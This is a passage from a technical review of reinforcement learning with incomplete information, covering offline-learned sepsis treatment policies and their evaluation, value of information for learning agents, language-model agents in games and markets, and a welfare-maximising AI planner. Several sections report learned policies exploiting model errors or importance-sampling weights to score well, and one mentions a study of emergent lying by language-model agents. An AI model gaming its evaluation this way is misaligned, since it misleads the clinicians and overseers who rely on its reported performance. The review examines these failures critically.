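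The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. A value of 84.5 on this scale corresponds to a mortality of roughly 8% or less, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy would therefore have had to prevent at least half of the deaths by adjusting two treatments that the patients could already get. Komorowski and colleagues noted that over the previous 10 to 15 years, attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed. They called for prospective trials before anyone used the system.

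### Judging a new policy from old records

Nobody had treated a patient according to the AI Clinician's policy, so its value had to come from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

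Here π is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' policy estimated from the records, and the product runs over every step of the patient's stay. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version of the method, which divides by the sum or average of the weights to make the estimate less variable.

The weights correct for differences between the two policies only if the recorded state s contains everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. In the drug example, the records show only that doctors treated half of all patients. To evaluate a policy of treating nobody, the method gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0, and estimates survival at 0.76.

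| Policy | True survival | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Doctors' treatment | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Treat nobody | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The estimates reverse the true ranking of the three policies. If the records included severity, the few untreated severe cases would each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, the untreated mild cases would each get 1/0.9, and the estimate for treating nobody would be the correct 0.60. When severity is missing from the records, the evaluation therefore favors the same wrong policy that the agent learned from them. Testing in other hospitals doesn't help if doctors there also give more treatment to sicker patients.

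Real evaluations have produced this kind of result. A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested several evaluation methods on sepsis records from the same Boston database. (Three of its authors also worked on the AI Clinician.) Under one version of weighted importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat all the others, including the doctors' treatment. That estimate used only patients who had received neither, and they were less sick to begin with.

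Very few patients count towards such an estimate. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each step, they will agree with it throughout a 13-step stay only about 1% of the time. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even under a policy that took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight. More records would help with this problem but not with confounding, and the number needed grows exponentially with the length of stay.

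Komorowski and colleagues tried to use every patient by evaluating a slightly randomised version of their policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. Every patient then gets some weight, but usually little. If the 1% is spread evenly across the 24 actions, a patient whose treatment differs from the recommendation just once gets less than 1/2,000 of the weight they would have had if it had matched, other things being equal.

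Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that a policy must be good if patients whose doses matched it died least often. They plotted mortality against the difference between the actual dose and the recommended one. The learned policy gave a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, but so did a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small, so a large difference usually meant the patient had received a large dose, and doctors give large doses to the sickest patients. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is therefore weak evidence for its policy.

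Learned policies in these experiments tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better. The policy's estimated value under the learned model was also about 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. One would expect this from model exploitation.

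The choice of states also strongly affected the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 clusters several times, changing only the clustering algorithm's random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the AI Clinician paper's results had the same anomaly, with a policy of giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors' policy in most of its 500 models.

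They also built their own version of the agent from the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They argued that an agent can improve its score by departing from the doctors' treatment in difficult cases, because importance sampling then gives the deaths in those cases almost no weight.

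They also criticize the four-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug, and the pressure can recover within one step. The record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. An agent could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that this bias does not explain their own agent's score, because the agent gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and different patients, and that one patient's history proves nothing. They added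 that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device.

The objections to the reproduction are fair. An agent trained only on patients who received both drugs can't learn much about when to leave one out. The point about vasopressors also has some merit, since simple confounding by severity should push an agent towards giving less of them. But it doesn't show that 84.5 is close to the policy's true value. An estimator that scores giving no treatment higher than ordinary care is clearly sensitive to which patients match a policy, and the patients who matched the AI Clinician may also have been unusual.

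To show that their world model was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, and the real figure was 22.5%. A confounded model would also pass this test. In the drug example, a model learned from the records correctly predicts a survival rate of 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.65 under the doctors' treatment, but it wrongly predicts what happens if the treatment changes.

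### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but they have little evidence from trials about when to do so. In a larger study of this narrower question, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a timing rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

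The study used one-hour steps, which reduces the problem with fast-acting drugs. The agent decided only whether to start vasopressin. Its rule would have started the drug in 87% of the patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with the doctors' 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

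The records lacked some important information, such as the source of the infection and how soon doctors had controlled that source. Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the whole result. This strength, called the E-value, was 1.46, which means a factor would be enough if it made patients 46% more likely to receive treatment that agreed with the rule and changed their risk of death by a similar ratio. Such a factor would be fairly weak compared with severity in the drug example, where severe cases are nine times as likely as mild ones to get treatment and three to five times as likely to die.

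Hidden severity like that in the example would probably make vasopressin look worse than it is, since doctors tend to add a second drug when a patient is deteriorating. If severity were the only thing missing from the records, the true benefit might be even larger than the study found. But other hidden factors could make vasopressin look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself save lives. Teams that start vasopressin early may also be quicker with antibiotics or surgery.

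The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. When they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortened the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, the value that indicates no effect. The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps, and when they weighted every part of the reward equally.

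Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS as a case study in how doctors should read such research. They warn of state aliasing, because the agent sees 14 current measurements but not whether the patient has been getting better or worse. They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death, adds 1 when the norepinephrine dose falls, and gives other small rewards for better readings. Over a long stay, these small rewards can outweigh the penalty for a death, which 20 points would cancel before discounting.

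Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have had less favourable results. According to Murray and colleagues, the relative risk of death in these trials was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. This doesn't refute OVISS, because the trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, and the benefit may depend on timing. But the claim of a large reduction in mortality is still based only on old records.

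### Estimating what the records leave out

Sometimes it is possible to correct for a hidden factor without ever observing it directly. Take again the score that classifies 80% of patients correctly, and suppose that researchers know this error rate. Treated patients who survived make up 27% of all patients, of whom 18.9 percentage points had a high score and 8.1 had a low one. If s is the share of all patients who were severe cases, received treatment and survived, and m is the same share for mild cases, then

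0.8s + 0.2m = 0.189

0.2s + 0.8m = 0.081

The solution is s = 0.225 and m = 0.045. The same calculation for all treated patients, including those who died, gives 0.45 and 0.05. Survival with the drug is therefore 0.225/0.45 = 0.50 in severe cases and 0.045/0.05 = 0.90 in mild ones, which are the correct values. Survival without the drug, calculated the same way, is 0.40 in severe cases and 0.80 in mild ones, so the drug no longer appears harmful.

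The score is therefore enough when the analysis allows for its errors, even though it was nearly useless as a direct substitute for severity. This works only if the errors depend only on the patient's true severity. If the doctors had partly relied on the score when deciding whom to treat, these equations would give the wrong answer.

In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. Proximal methods don't require them, because they use several separate measurements of the same hidden condition. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea to sequences of decisions under partial observability. One of its experiments used simulated sepsis patients, described by four vital measurements and whether they had diabetes, with 10,000 recorded histories per run. Researchers can check a policy's estimated value by running the policy in the simulator, but they can't do this with hospital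 records.

Another approach gives the agent a belief about the patient's condition. *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients* (2017) describes an earlier system by Nemati and colleagues that dosed heparin, a blood thinner. The system treated dosing as a POMDP and estimated each patient's state from the observations. This can reduce aliasing, because a belief can reflect how the patient's readings have changed. But it doesn't remove confounding if the doctors acted on information that wasn't reflected in the observations.

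As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can verify that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at when they make treatment decisions.

### Tests with patients and doctors

Researchers still publish new sepsis treatment policies that they have tested only on old records. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports that its agent scored 9.18 under weighted importance sampling and the doctors scored 8.60, and it calls for prospective validation.

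No randomised trial seems to have tested a sepsis policy learned by reinforcement learning so far. The AI Clinician, one such policy, has reached hospitals only in a limited way. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is an observational study in four British intensive care units that aims to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. Even if it succeeds, it won't show whether following the software's advice saves lives.

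The VASSPR trial comes closer to testing the OVISS result. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, it assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The assignment doesn't depend on how sick a patient looks, so hidden severity should be similar under both strategies. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of 31 July 2026. The trial can test whether starting earlier is better on average, but not whether the learned rule, which also uses organ failure and other measurements, is better than a fixed threshold.

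A policy that scores well on past records may also have a different effect once doctors are free to depart from it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that recommends whichever treatment has the lowest predicted mortality over the hospital stay. The system is not strictly reinforcement learning, since it doesn't plan a sequence of treatments. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored significantly higher overall than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

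The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time, even though the system had a higher average score than doctors on old records.

Physicians who saw the recommendation nevertheless chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They often moved from a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment, and some said the advice made them think harder about the case. The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, and the measure was expert opinion, not survival. Still, an evaluation that assumes doctors follow every recommendation would have badly misjudged this system's effect.

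### Patients who are dying

Records rarely show whether doctors believed a patient could recover. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that current models can't distinguish sepsis that treatment could reverse from sepsis that is part of dying. (Illich was a social critic who objected to the medicalisation of death.) Komorowski and one of his co-authors also worked on the AI Clinician.

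If doctors reduce treatment because a patient is dying, the records link less treatment to death, which is the opposite of the confounding in the drug example. An agent may then learn to treat dying patients more aggressively. The AI Clinician study tried to prevent this by excluding patients who had died within 24 hours of the end of the data and whose vasopressors had been stopped by then. That rule can catch only withdrawals that leave this pattern in the records, so it would miss a patient for whom doctors had decided never to start vasopressors.

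Komorowski and colleagues also question whether survival should be the only aim. A reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death gives no weight to comfort, dignity or whether the patient wanted the treatment. An agent with perfect knowledge of every patient's condition would still pursue a small chance of survival, however much suffering the treatment caused. They propose that AI should also help identify patients who are unlikely to benefit from further treatment, so that doctors can discuss with them and their families what they want. This would require data on patients' preferences and a way to recognise when sepsis is no longer reversible.

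## Learning agents with noisy or coarse perception

Better hospital records would help with many of the problems in learning treatment policies. But more information doesn't always help an agent. In the water-supply example, the village would have been better off without its test, because the agent misread the results.

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, study agents that treat whatever they observe as the true state. Poor perception usually lowers the agents' reward but raises it in a few environments. The largest gain comes when two agents face a social dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do.

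### Why information can't hurt an ideal agent

Suppose an agent with belief b picks the action a with the highest expected value Q(b, a). If it gets a free observation o first, its belief changes to bₒ and it can choose again. On average over the possible observations,

E[ maxₐ Q(bₒ, a) ] ≥ maxₐ Q(b, a)

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) gives a short proof that an observation can't make the agent do worse on average. The agent can always ignore the observation and do as well as it would have without it, and it changes its action only when another one looks better. A particular observation may still mislead it. The result is a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

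Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, prove the same for long sequences of decisions about inspecting and repairing ageing structures. The guarantee holds for the optimal policy, but not necessarily for the locally optimal policies that engineers typically use.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each observation means and picks the best action, but a learner may do neither. It also assumes that other agents' behaviour stays fixed. If they act differently because this agent can see more, all of the agents can end up worse off.

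### Equations for an average learner

Barfuss and Mann's agents use one-step temporal-difference learning, like the critic in Gözel's problem. By default they have no memory. Single runs are noisy, so Barfuss and Mann derive equations for the agents' average behaviour.

They start from the observation function O(o | s), the probability of observing o in state s, and the policy X(a | o), the probability of choosing action a after observing o. Together these give the agent's behaviour in each true state:

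Y(a | s) = Σₒ O(o | s) X(a | o)

This behaviour and the transition function determine P(s), how often each state occurs in the long run. Bayes' rule then gives the mix of states behind each observation:

B(s | o) = O(o | s) P(s) ÷ Σₛ′ O(o | s′) P(s′)

Barfuss and Mann call B a belief, but the agent never calculates it. B matters because the rewards that follow an observation are an average over the states in this mix.

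B also depends on the agent's policy. Suppose there are two states, left and right, and 40% of readings are wrong. If the agent spends half its time in each state, a reading of "left" is correct 60% of the time. If it spends 90% of its time in the left state, the same reading is correct 93% of the time.

Averaging over B gives R(o, a), the mean reward for action a after observation o, and N(o, a), the mean value of the best action at the next observation. The policy then changes to

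X_new(a | o) ∝ X(a | o) × exp( αβ[ (1 − γ)R(o, a) + γN(o, a) − ln X(a | o)/β ] )

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The learning rate is α. The intensity of choice, β, sets how strongly the agent favours the action that looks best, so a low β means more exploration. A high β also makes each update larger. The experiments report β′ = β(1 − γ), which keeps the balance between exploring and exploiting the same when γ changes. With several agents, the averages also run over what the others do.

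The equations are exact for an agent that collects unlimited experience between updates. A simulated learner that collected 1,024 steps at a time followed them closely.

### Trapped by useless readings

The first experiment adds noise to the two-state problem from Singh and colleagues. The agent earns 1 for moving to the other state and −1 for staying. The table shows its average reward per step and how many updates it took to reach it, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

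| Wrong readings | More exploration (β′ = 40) | Less exploration (β′ = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, after about 18 updates | 1, after 3 updates |
| 49% | 0.013, after about 600 | 0.02, after at most 250 |
| 50% | 0, after about 580 | Near −1, never settles |

Exploring less is faster when readings are accurate, and it helps even when 49% of them are wrong. In that case, an agent that always trusts its reading is right 51% of the time and earns 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average.

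When the readings are useless, the less exploratory agent switches back and forth between two bad policies. At first it almost always chooses Left, so it stays in the left state and loses 1 at every step. The agent learns from this experience that Right would have earned a reward, and the next update makes it choose Right almost always. It moves once, earns 1, and then stays in the right state, losing 1 per step until the next update switches it back.

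The trap results partly from the method, because the single reward for moving has no effect when agents have unlimited experience between updates. Barfuss and Mann say the case should be re-examined with agents that update while they act.

An agent that also remembers its last action learns the alternating policy described in the first section. It reaches the optimum of 1 within two updates, even when the readings are useless.

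### When foresight hurts

The second environment is a small grid with 11 positions. One corner gives a reward of 1, and the position below it gives a penalty of 1. The agent restarts at a random position after reaching either one. A partly blind agent can sense only whether there is a wall to its east or west.

An agent that sees its position learns the best policy with γ = 0.99 and β′ = 50, and does worse with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20. The partly blind agent learns its best policy with the lower values. Exploration helps it for the same reason random moves helped the robot in the two identical halls.

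Barfuss and Mann suggest that distant rewards are little use to an agent that doesn't know where it is. One-step learning probably adds to the problem, since γ multiplies the estimated value of the next observation, and state aliasing distorts that estimate. A longer lookahead, which helped Gözel's learner, might be a better remedy than a lower γ, but Barfuss and Mann didn't try it.

The score in this experiment is the average reward per step, so γ is a setting of the learner and not part of the objective. A designer could lower γ without caring less about the future.

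Even with the best settings, the partly blind agent earned roughly a tenth as much as the sighted one. When it remembered either its last action or its last observation, the gap shrank by about half. With the last action in memory, a high γ again worked best.

### Seeing a resource in bands

The third environment is a renewable resource that grows logistically, like the fish stocks in the fishery section. The agent can harvest nothing, 20% less than the largest amount that can regrow in one step, or 20% more than that amount. If the stock is zero before or after the harvest, the agent gets only 10% of the usual reward.

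This agent sees stock levels without random error, but it may see several neighbouring levels as one. Barfuss and Mann tried every way of grouping neighbouring levels for resources with six to nine levels. With nine levels, there are 256 groupings, including the fully accurate one. They ran each grouping from 100 random starting policies, with γ = 0.9.

Most coarse views lowered the average reward, and the coarsest lowered it most, but a few views of intermediate detail raised it by around 1%. Most coarse views also made learning about 10% faster. The views with the fastest learning all merged levels 0 and 1 but kept levels 1 and 2 separate.

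The 1% gain is possible because the agent learns to maximise discounted reward but is scored on undiscounted average reward. With eight stock levels, the agent with accurate perception earned exactly as much as the best policy for its discounted objective, while the best policy for average reward earned 1.9% more. The successful coarse views made the agent harvest as if it were more patient than its discount factor implies, which is an improvement only if the designer wanted a more patient agent.

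### Two agents that can't tell which game they are in

The benefit is much larger in the fourth environment. In each round, two agents play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. The table shows one agent's payoffs.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
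| Stag Hunt | 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating gives a higher payoff if the other agent cooperates. Agents that can tell the games apart usually learn to defect in the first and cooperate in the second, with an average payoff of 2.5.

Agents that can't tell the games apart in effect play the average game. In that game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, while mutual cooperation earns each agent 5, so neither has a reason to stop cooperating.

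Full cooperation can sustain itself even when perception is partly informative, as long as more than a quarter of readings are wrong. If a share ν of readings are wrong, an agent that reads "Prisoner's Dilemma" and has a partner who always cooperates can expect 6(1 − ν) + 2ν from defecting. This is less than the 5 it can expect from cooperating when ν is above 0.25.

A little noise only does harm, however. In the simulations, with 100 random starting policies at each noise level, the average reward first fell to about 2, because the agents sometimes defected in a Stag Hunt by mistake. Only at higher noise did it jump to 5. Some runs ended in mutual defection and a reward of 0 even then. (The discount factor was 0.5, but it makes no difference here, because the agents' actions don't affect which game comes next.)

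The benefit also depends on the payoffs and on how often each game occurs. If the Prisoner's Dilemma made up more than three quarters of the rounds, defecting alone would earn more than 5 on average, and ignorance wouldn't help.

Ignorance has to be mutual as well. Suppose agent 1 sees the game and agent 2 has useless readings. Agent 2 learns always to cooperate, and agent 1 exploits this in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Leaving out the effects of exploration, the payoffs give these average rewards:

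| Who can tell the games apart | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only agent 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |

Blinding one agent raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.75 and the product from 6.25 to 11, but lowers the minimum from 2.5 to 2. A utilitarian or Nash planner would therefore prefer blinding one agent to full information, but an egalitarian planner would not. All three would prefer to blind both agents.

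Given the choice, each agent would choose to see, because it does better by seeing whether or not the other does. But both do worse when both see than when neither does, so the choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and Mann conclude that useful uncertainty may need an outside authority to maintain it or an environment that imposes it.

Their last experiment is a contest between a goalkeeper and a penalty kicker, who sometimes swap roles. Learning can cycle or become chaotic when both agents know their roles, but it settles down when neither does. The total reward is the same in both cases, so not knowing the roles makes learning more stable without improving welfare.

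### Late news in a market

Information can also be accurate but late. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems*, split the state into a part that agents see at once and a part that they see δ steps later:

o(t) = [ s_I(t), s_D(t − δ) ]

In a simulated stock market, only the record of recent trades is delayed. Two traders learn with proximal policy optimisation. One is a market maker, which must always offer both to buy and to sell, and the other is a principal trader, which can buy, sell or wait. Another 24 traders follow fixed rules. Each trading day has 390 one-minute steps.

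As the delay got shorter, the principal trader earned more and the market maker earned less. Both could see the same news, but only the principal trader could act on it by changing sides or holding back.

The welfare measure multiplies the mean profit Ȳ by a penalty for inequality:

W = Ȳ × exp(−L), where L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln(Yᵢ/Ȳ)

L is the Theil-L index, which is zero when everyone earns the same. Substituting it into W gives the geometric mean of the profits, so this measure ranks outcomes as the Nash rule does. Dwarakanath and colleagues also tried a generalised entropy index, Σᵢ[(Yᵢ/Ȳ)^κ − 1] / (nκ(κ − 1)) with κ = 6, which is more sensitive to one trader earning far more than the others. Welfare peaked at a delay of 300 minutes on both measures.

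This is weak evidence that markets should publish trades five hours late. The measures count only the two learning traders, who earn much of their money from the other 24. With less delay, both learners offered prices closer to the market price, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else. More transparency might well score better on a measure that included all 26 traders.

### Later tests with deep reinforcement learning

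For single agents, the clearest recent benefit comes from hiding information only during training. In *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, Islam and Huber (2026) masked random parts of the camera image while training a world model, then tested it with complete images. Planning with the model improved in three of four simulated control tasks and barely changed in the fourth. They attribute this to masking making the model learn how the world moves, which training does little to encourage when the current image provides all the information. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a critic given a few well-chosen hidden signals during training can match or outperform one given the full state.

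In groups, the effect of information depends largely on how agents would use it. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 agents choose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents could see a partner's identity but only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. Defectors used the identities to find partners who always cooperated and to avoid those who retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past actions, cooperation rose above 50%, and knowing identities no longer made a significant difference.

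Information can also be what keeps cooperation going. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse learners who pay a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, and who see the partner's reputation with probability q. Under a simple rule in which helping earns a good reputation, learners keep helping partners in good standing only if

γq > c/b

If the benefit of cooperation is three times its cost and the discount factor γ is 0.9, agents need to see reputations more than 37% of the time. Below that, a bad reputation reduces an agent's future rewards too little to deter selfishness. Hiding reputations stops agents from rewarding cooperation. By contrast, hiding the game in Barfuss and Mann's experiment kept agents from defecting selectively.

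Noise can do similar damage. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes agents whose actions sometimes flip by accident. Their partners mistake the accidents for deliberate choices and respond in kind, and cooperation fails beyond a certain noise level. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents share one neural network and see only recent actions, so they can't tell stable cooperation from a brief spell of cooperation during a period of defection. Showing them training progress and the current level of exploration delayed the collapse of cooperation.

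### Language model agents

In recent tests of this kind, language models respond to what is in their prompts and don't learn by trial and error during the game. The tests therefore show how information changes behaviour without further training.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model play six games for 20 rounds. Every agent saw a summary of the group's last result, and they varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could also see. The table compares the discounted total welfare at the two extremes, with 12 runs at each.

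| Game | Sees nobody's actions | Sees everybody's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a better option | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guesses that must add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag Hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 |

Information helped in games where the individually attractive action was also good for the group, although it made no clear difference in one of them, the Stag Hunt. It did harm in the other three games. In the public goods game, each agent can put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The average contribution, inferred from the payoffs, fell from about 13 tokens to about 6 because agents who saw low contributions copied them.

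A single small model is weak evidence for a general rule. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a survival game. Agents attacked almost three times as often when they could see their neighbours' resources, but the average survival rate didn't change and coexistence was roughly twice as common.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each name a price once. The agents knew either exactly what the good was worth to each buyer and what it cost each seller (full information), or only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost (coarse information). Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade with coarse information but only 64.1% with full information. Grok 4.7 dropped further, from 97.4% to 62.1%. With full information,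 sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through.

When two agents swapped goods, the effect of exact values varied between models. They lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. Exact values were more useful in complicated markets. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and the other did about the same.

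Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that proposed trades to maximise the total gain, which both agents then had to accept. The result was close to the best possible in the same markets where agents negotiating directly had done better with less information.

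## A planner that maximises social welfare with an approximate model of society

The mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments did well because it had the exact value of each good to each agent. A planner for a whole society would not have these values. It would have to predict how each decision changes millions of lives, and then find out what people think of the result.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask how accurate a planner's world model must be before anyone can trust the planner to maximise social welfare. Their example is a government that sets tax rates and public spending. They prove that a sufficiently accurate model guarantees nearly optimal decisions, but the proof requires far more accuracy than any existing model of society has.

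### Society as a decision process

In a social Markov decision process, the state describes everybody in the society and the conditions they live in. The actions are the decisions that people have delegated to the planner. Person i has utility uᵢ(s) in state s, and the reward for an action is the expected welfare of the state it leads to:

r(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Wₚ(u(s′))

Wₚ is the p-mean from the first section. It includes the arithmetic mean (p = 1), the geometric mean (p = 0) and the minimum. All utilities lie between two positive limits, U_min and U_max. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an agent aligned if it always acts to maximise the value defined by these rewards.

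A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any starting state, its value has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of being within ε of the best possible. The definition includes a probability because the planner relies on random samples of people and of possible futures.

The choice of p depends partly on what the planner can find out about utilities. If people can only rank states, and nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out every p-mean. If the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not how well off they are, the arithmetic mean is the only p-mean it can use. The geometric mean requires more information, since it makes sense only if one person can be, say, twice as satisfied as another.

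### How accurate the model has to be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true transition probabilities T and the model's probabilities T̂:

D = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) ln[ T(s′ | s, a) / T̂(s′ | s, a) ]

This is zero if the two agree, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. An approximately aligned policy exists, and an algorithm can compute it, if in every state and for every action

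D < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest values any policy could have. The table shows the limit for a tolerance of 10% of that range. It also shows how far the model could overestimate a true chance of 50%, and how many observations would bring the standard error of an estimate down to that size.

| γ | Effective horizon | Limit on D | Highest allowed estimate of a 50% chance | Observations |
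|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00008 | 50.6% | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.000000125 | 50.025% | 4 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0000000000125 | 50.00025% | 40 billion |

A government can't introduce the same tax in the same society four million times, so it would have to build an equally accurate model from theory or from data on other situations.

The limit shrinks so fast because the horizon enters twice. A divergence of D can change the expected value of any quantity by at most √(2D) times its range. The planner's errors add up over the steps it looks ahead, and the resulting policy can then make a new mistake at every step. With an effective horizon of h, the loss can therefore reach

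2h²√(2D) × ΔW

Requiring this to be less than ε and solving for D gives the condition above, with h to the fourth power.

The condition is also strict about rare events. If the probability of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the model's estimate is 1 in 2,000, D is about 0.0002, which is too high even at γ = 0.5. So a model needs accurate probabilities as well as every possible outcome. *PAWBench* (2026) makes this point about models that generate video, which may produce all the outcomes that could follow an action but in the wrong proportions.

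Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner with a worse model might still do well. At γ = 0.9, the condition allows the model to misplace at most 0.025% of the probability. Lobel and Parr's argument, applied to this kind of reward, would allow about 0.5% if the planner could compute the best policy in its model exactly and knew everybody's utilities. Both figures, like the safe horizon, depend on the worst-modelled action in any state.

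The condition is also hard to check, because calculating D exactly requires the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy instead.

### Planning with imagined futures and polls

The planning algorithm extends a method called sparse sampling. For each available action, the planner draws several possible next states from its model. It describes these states to a random sample of citizens, who report how satisfied they would be in each. The planner combines the reports using the chosen p-mean, then averages the results to estimate the action's immediate reward.

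To estimate what comes later, the planner draws more next states and repeats the whole procedure from each of them, down to a fixed depth. It then takes the action with the highest total. The number of samples doesn't depend on how many states are possible, so the method works even if there are infinitely many.

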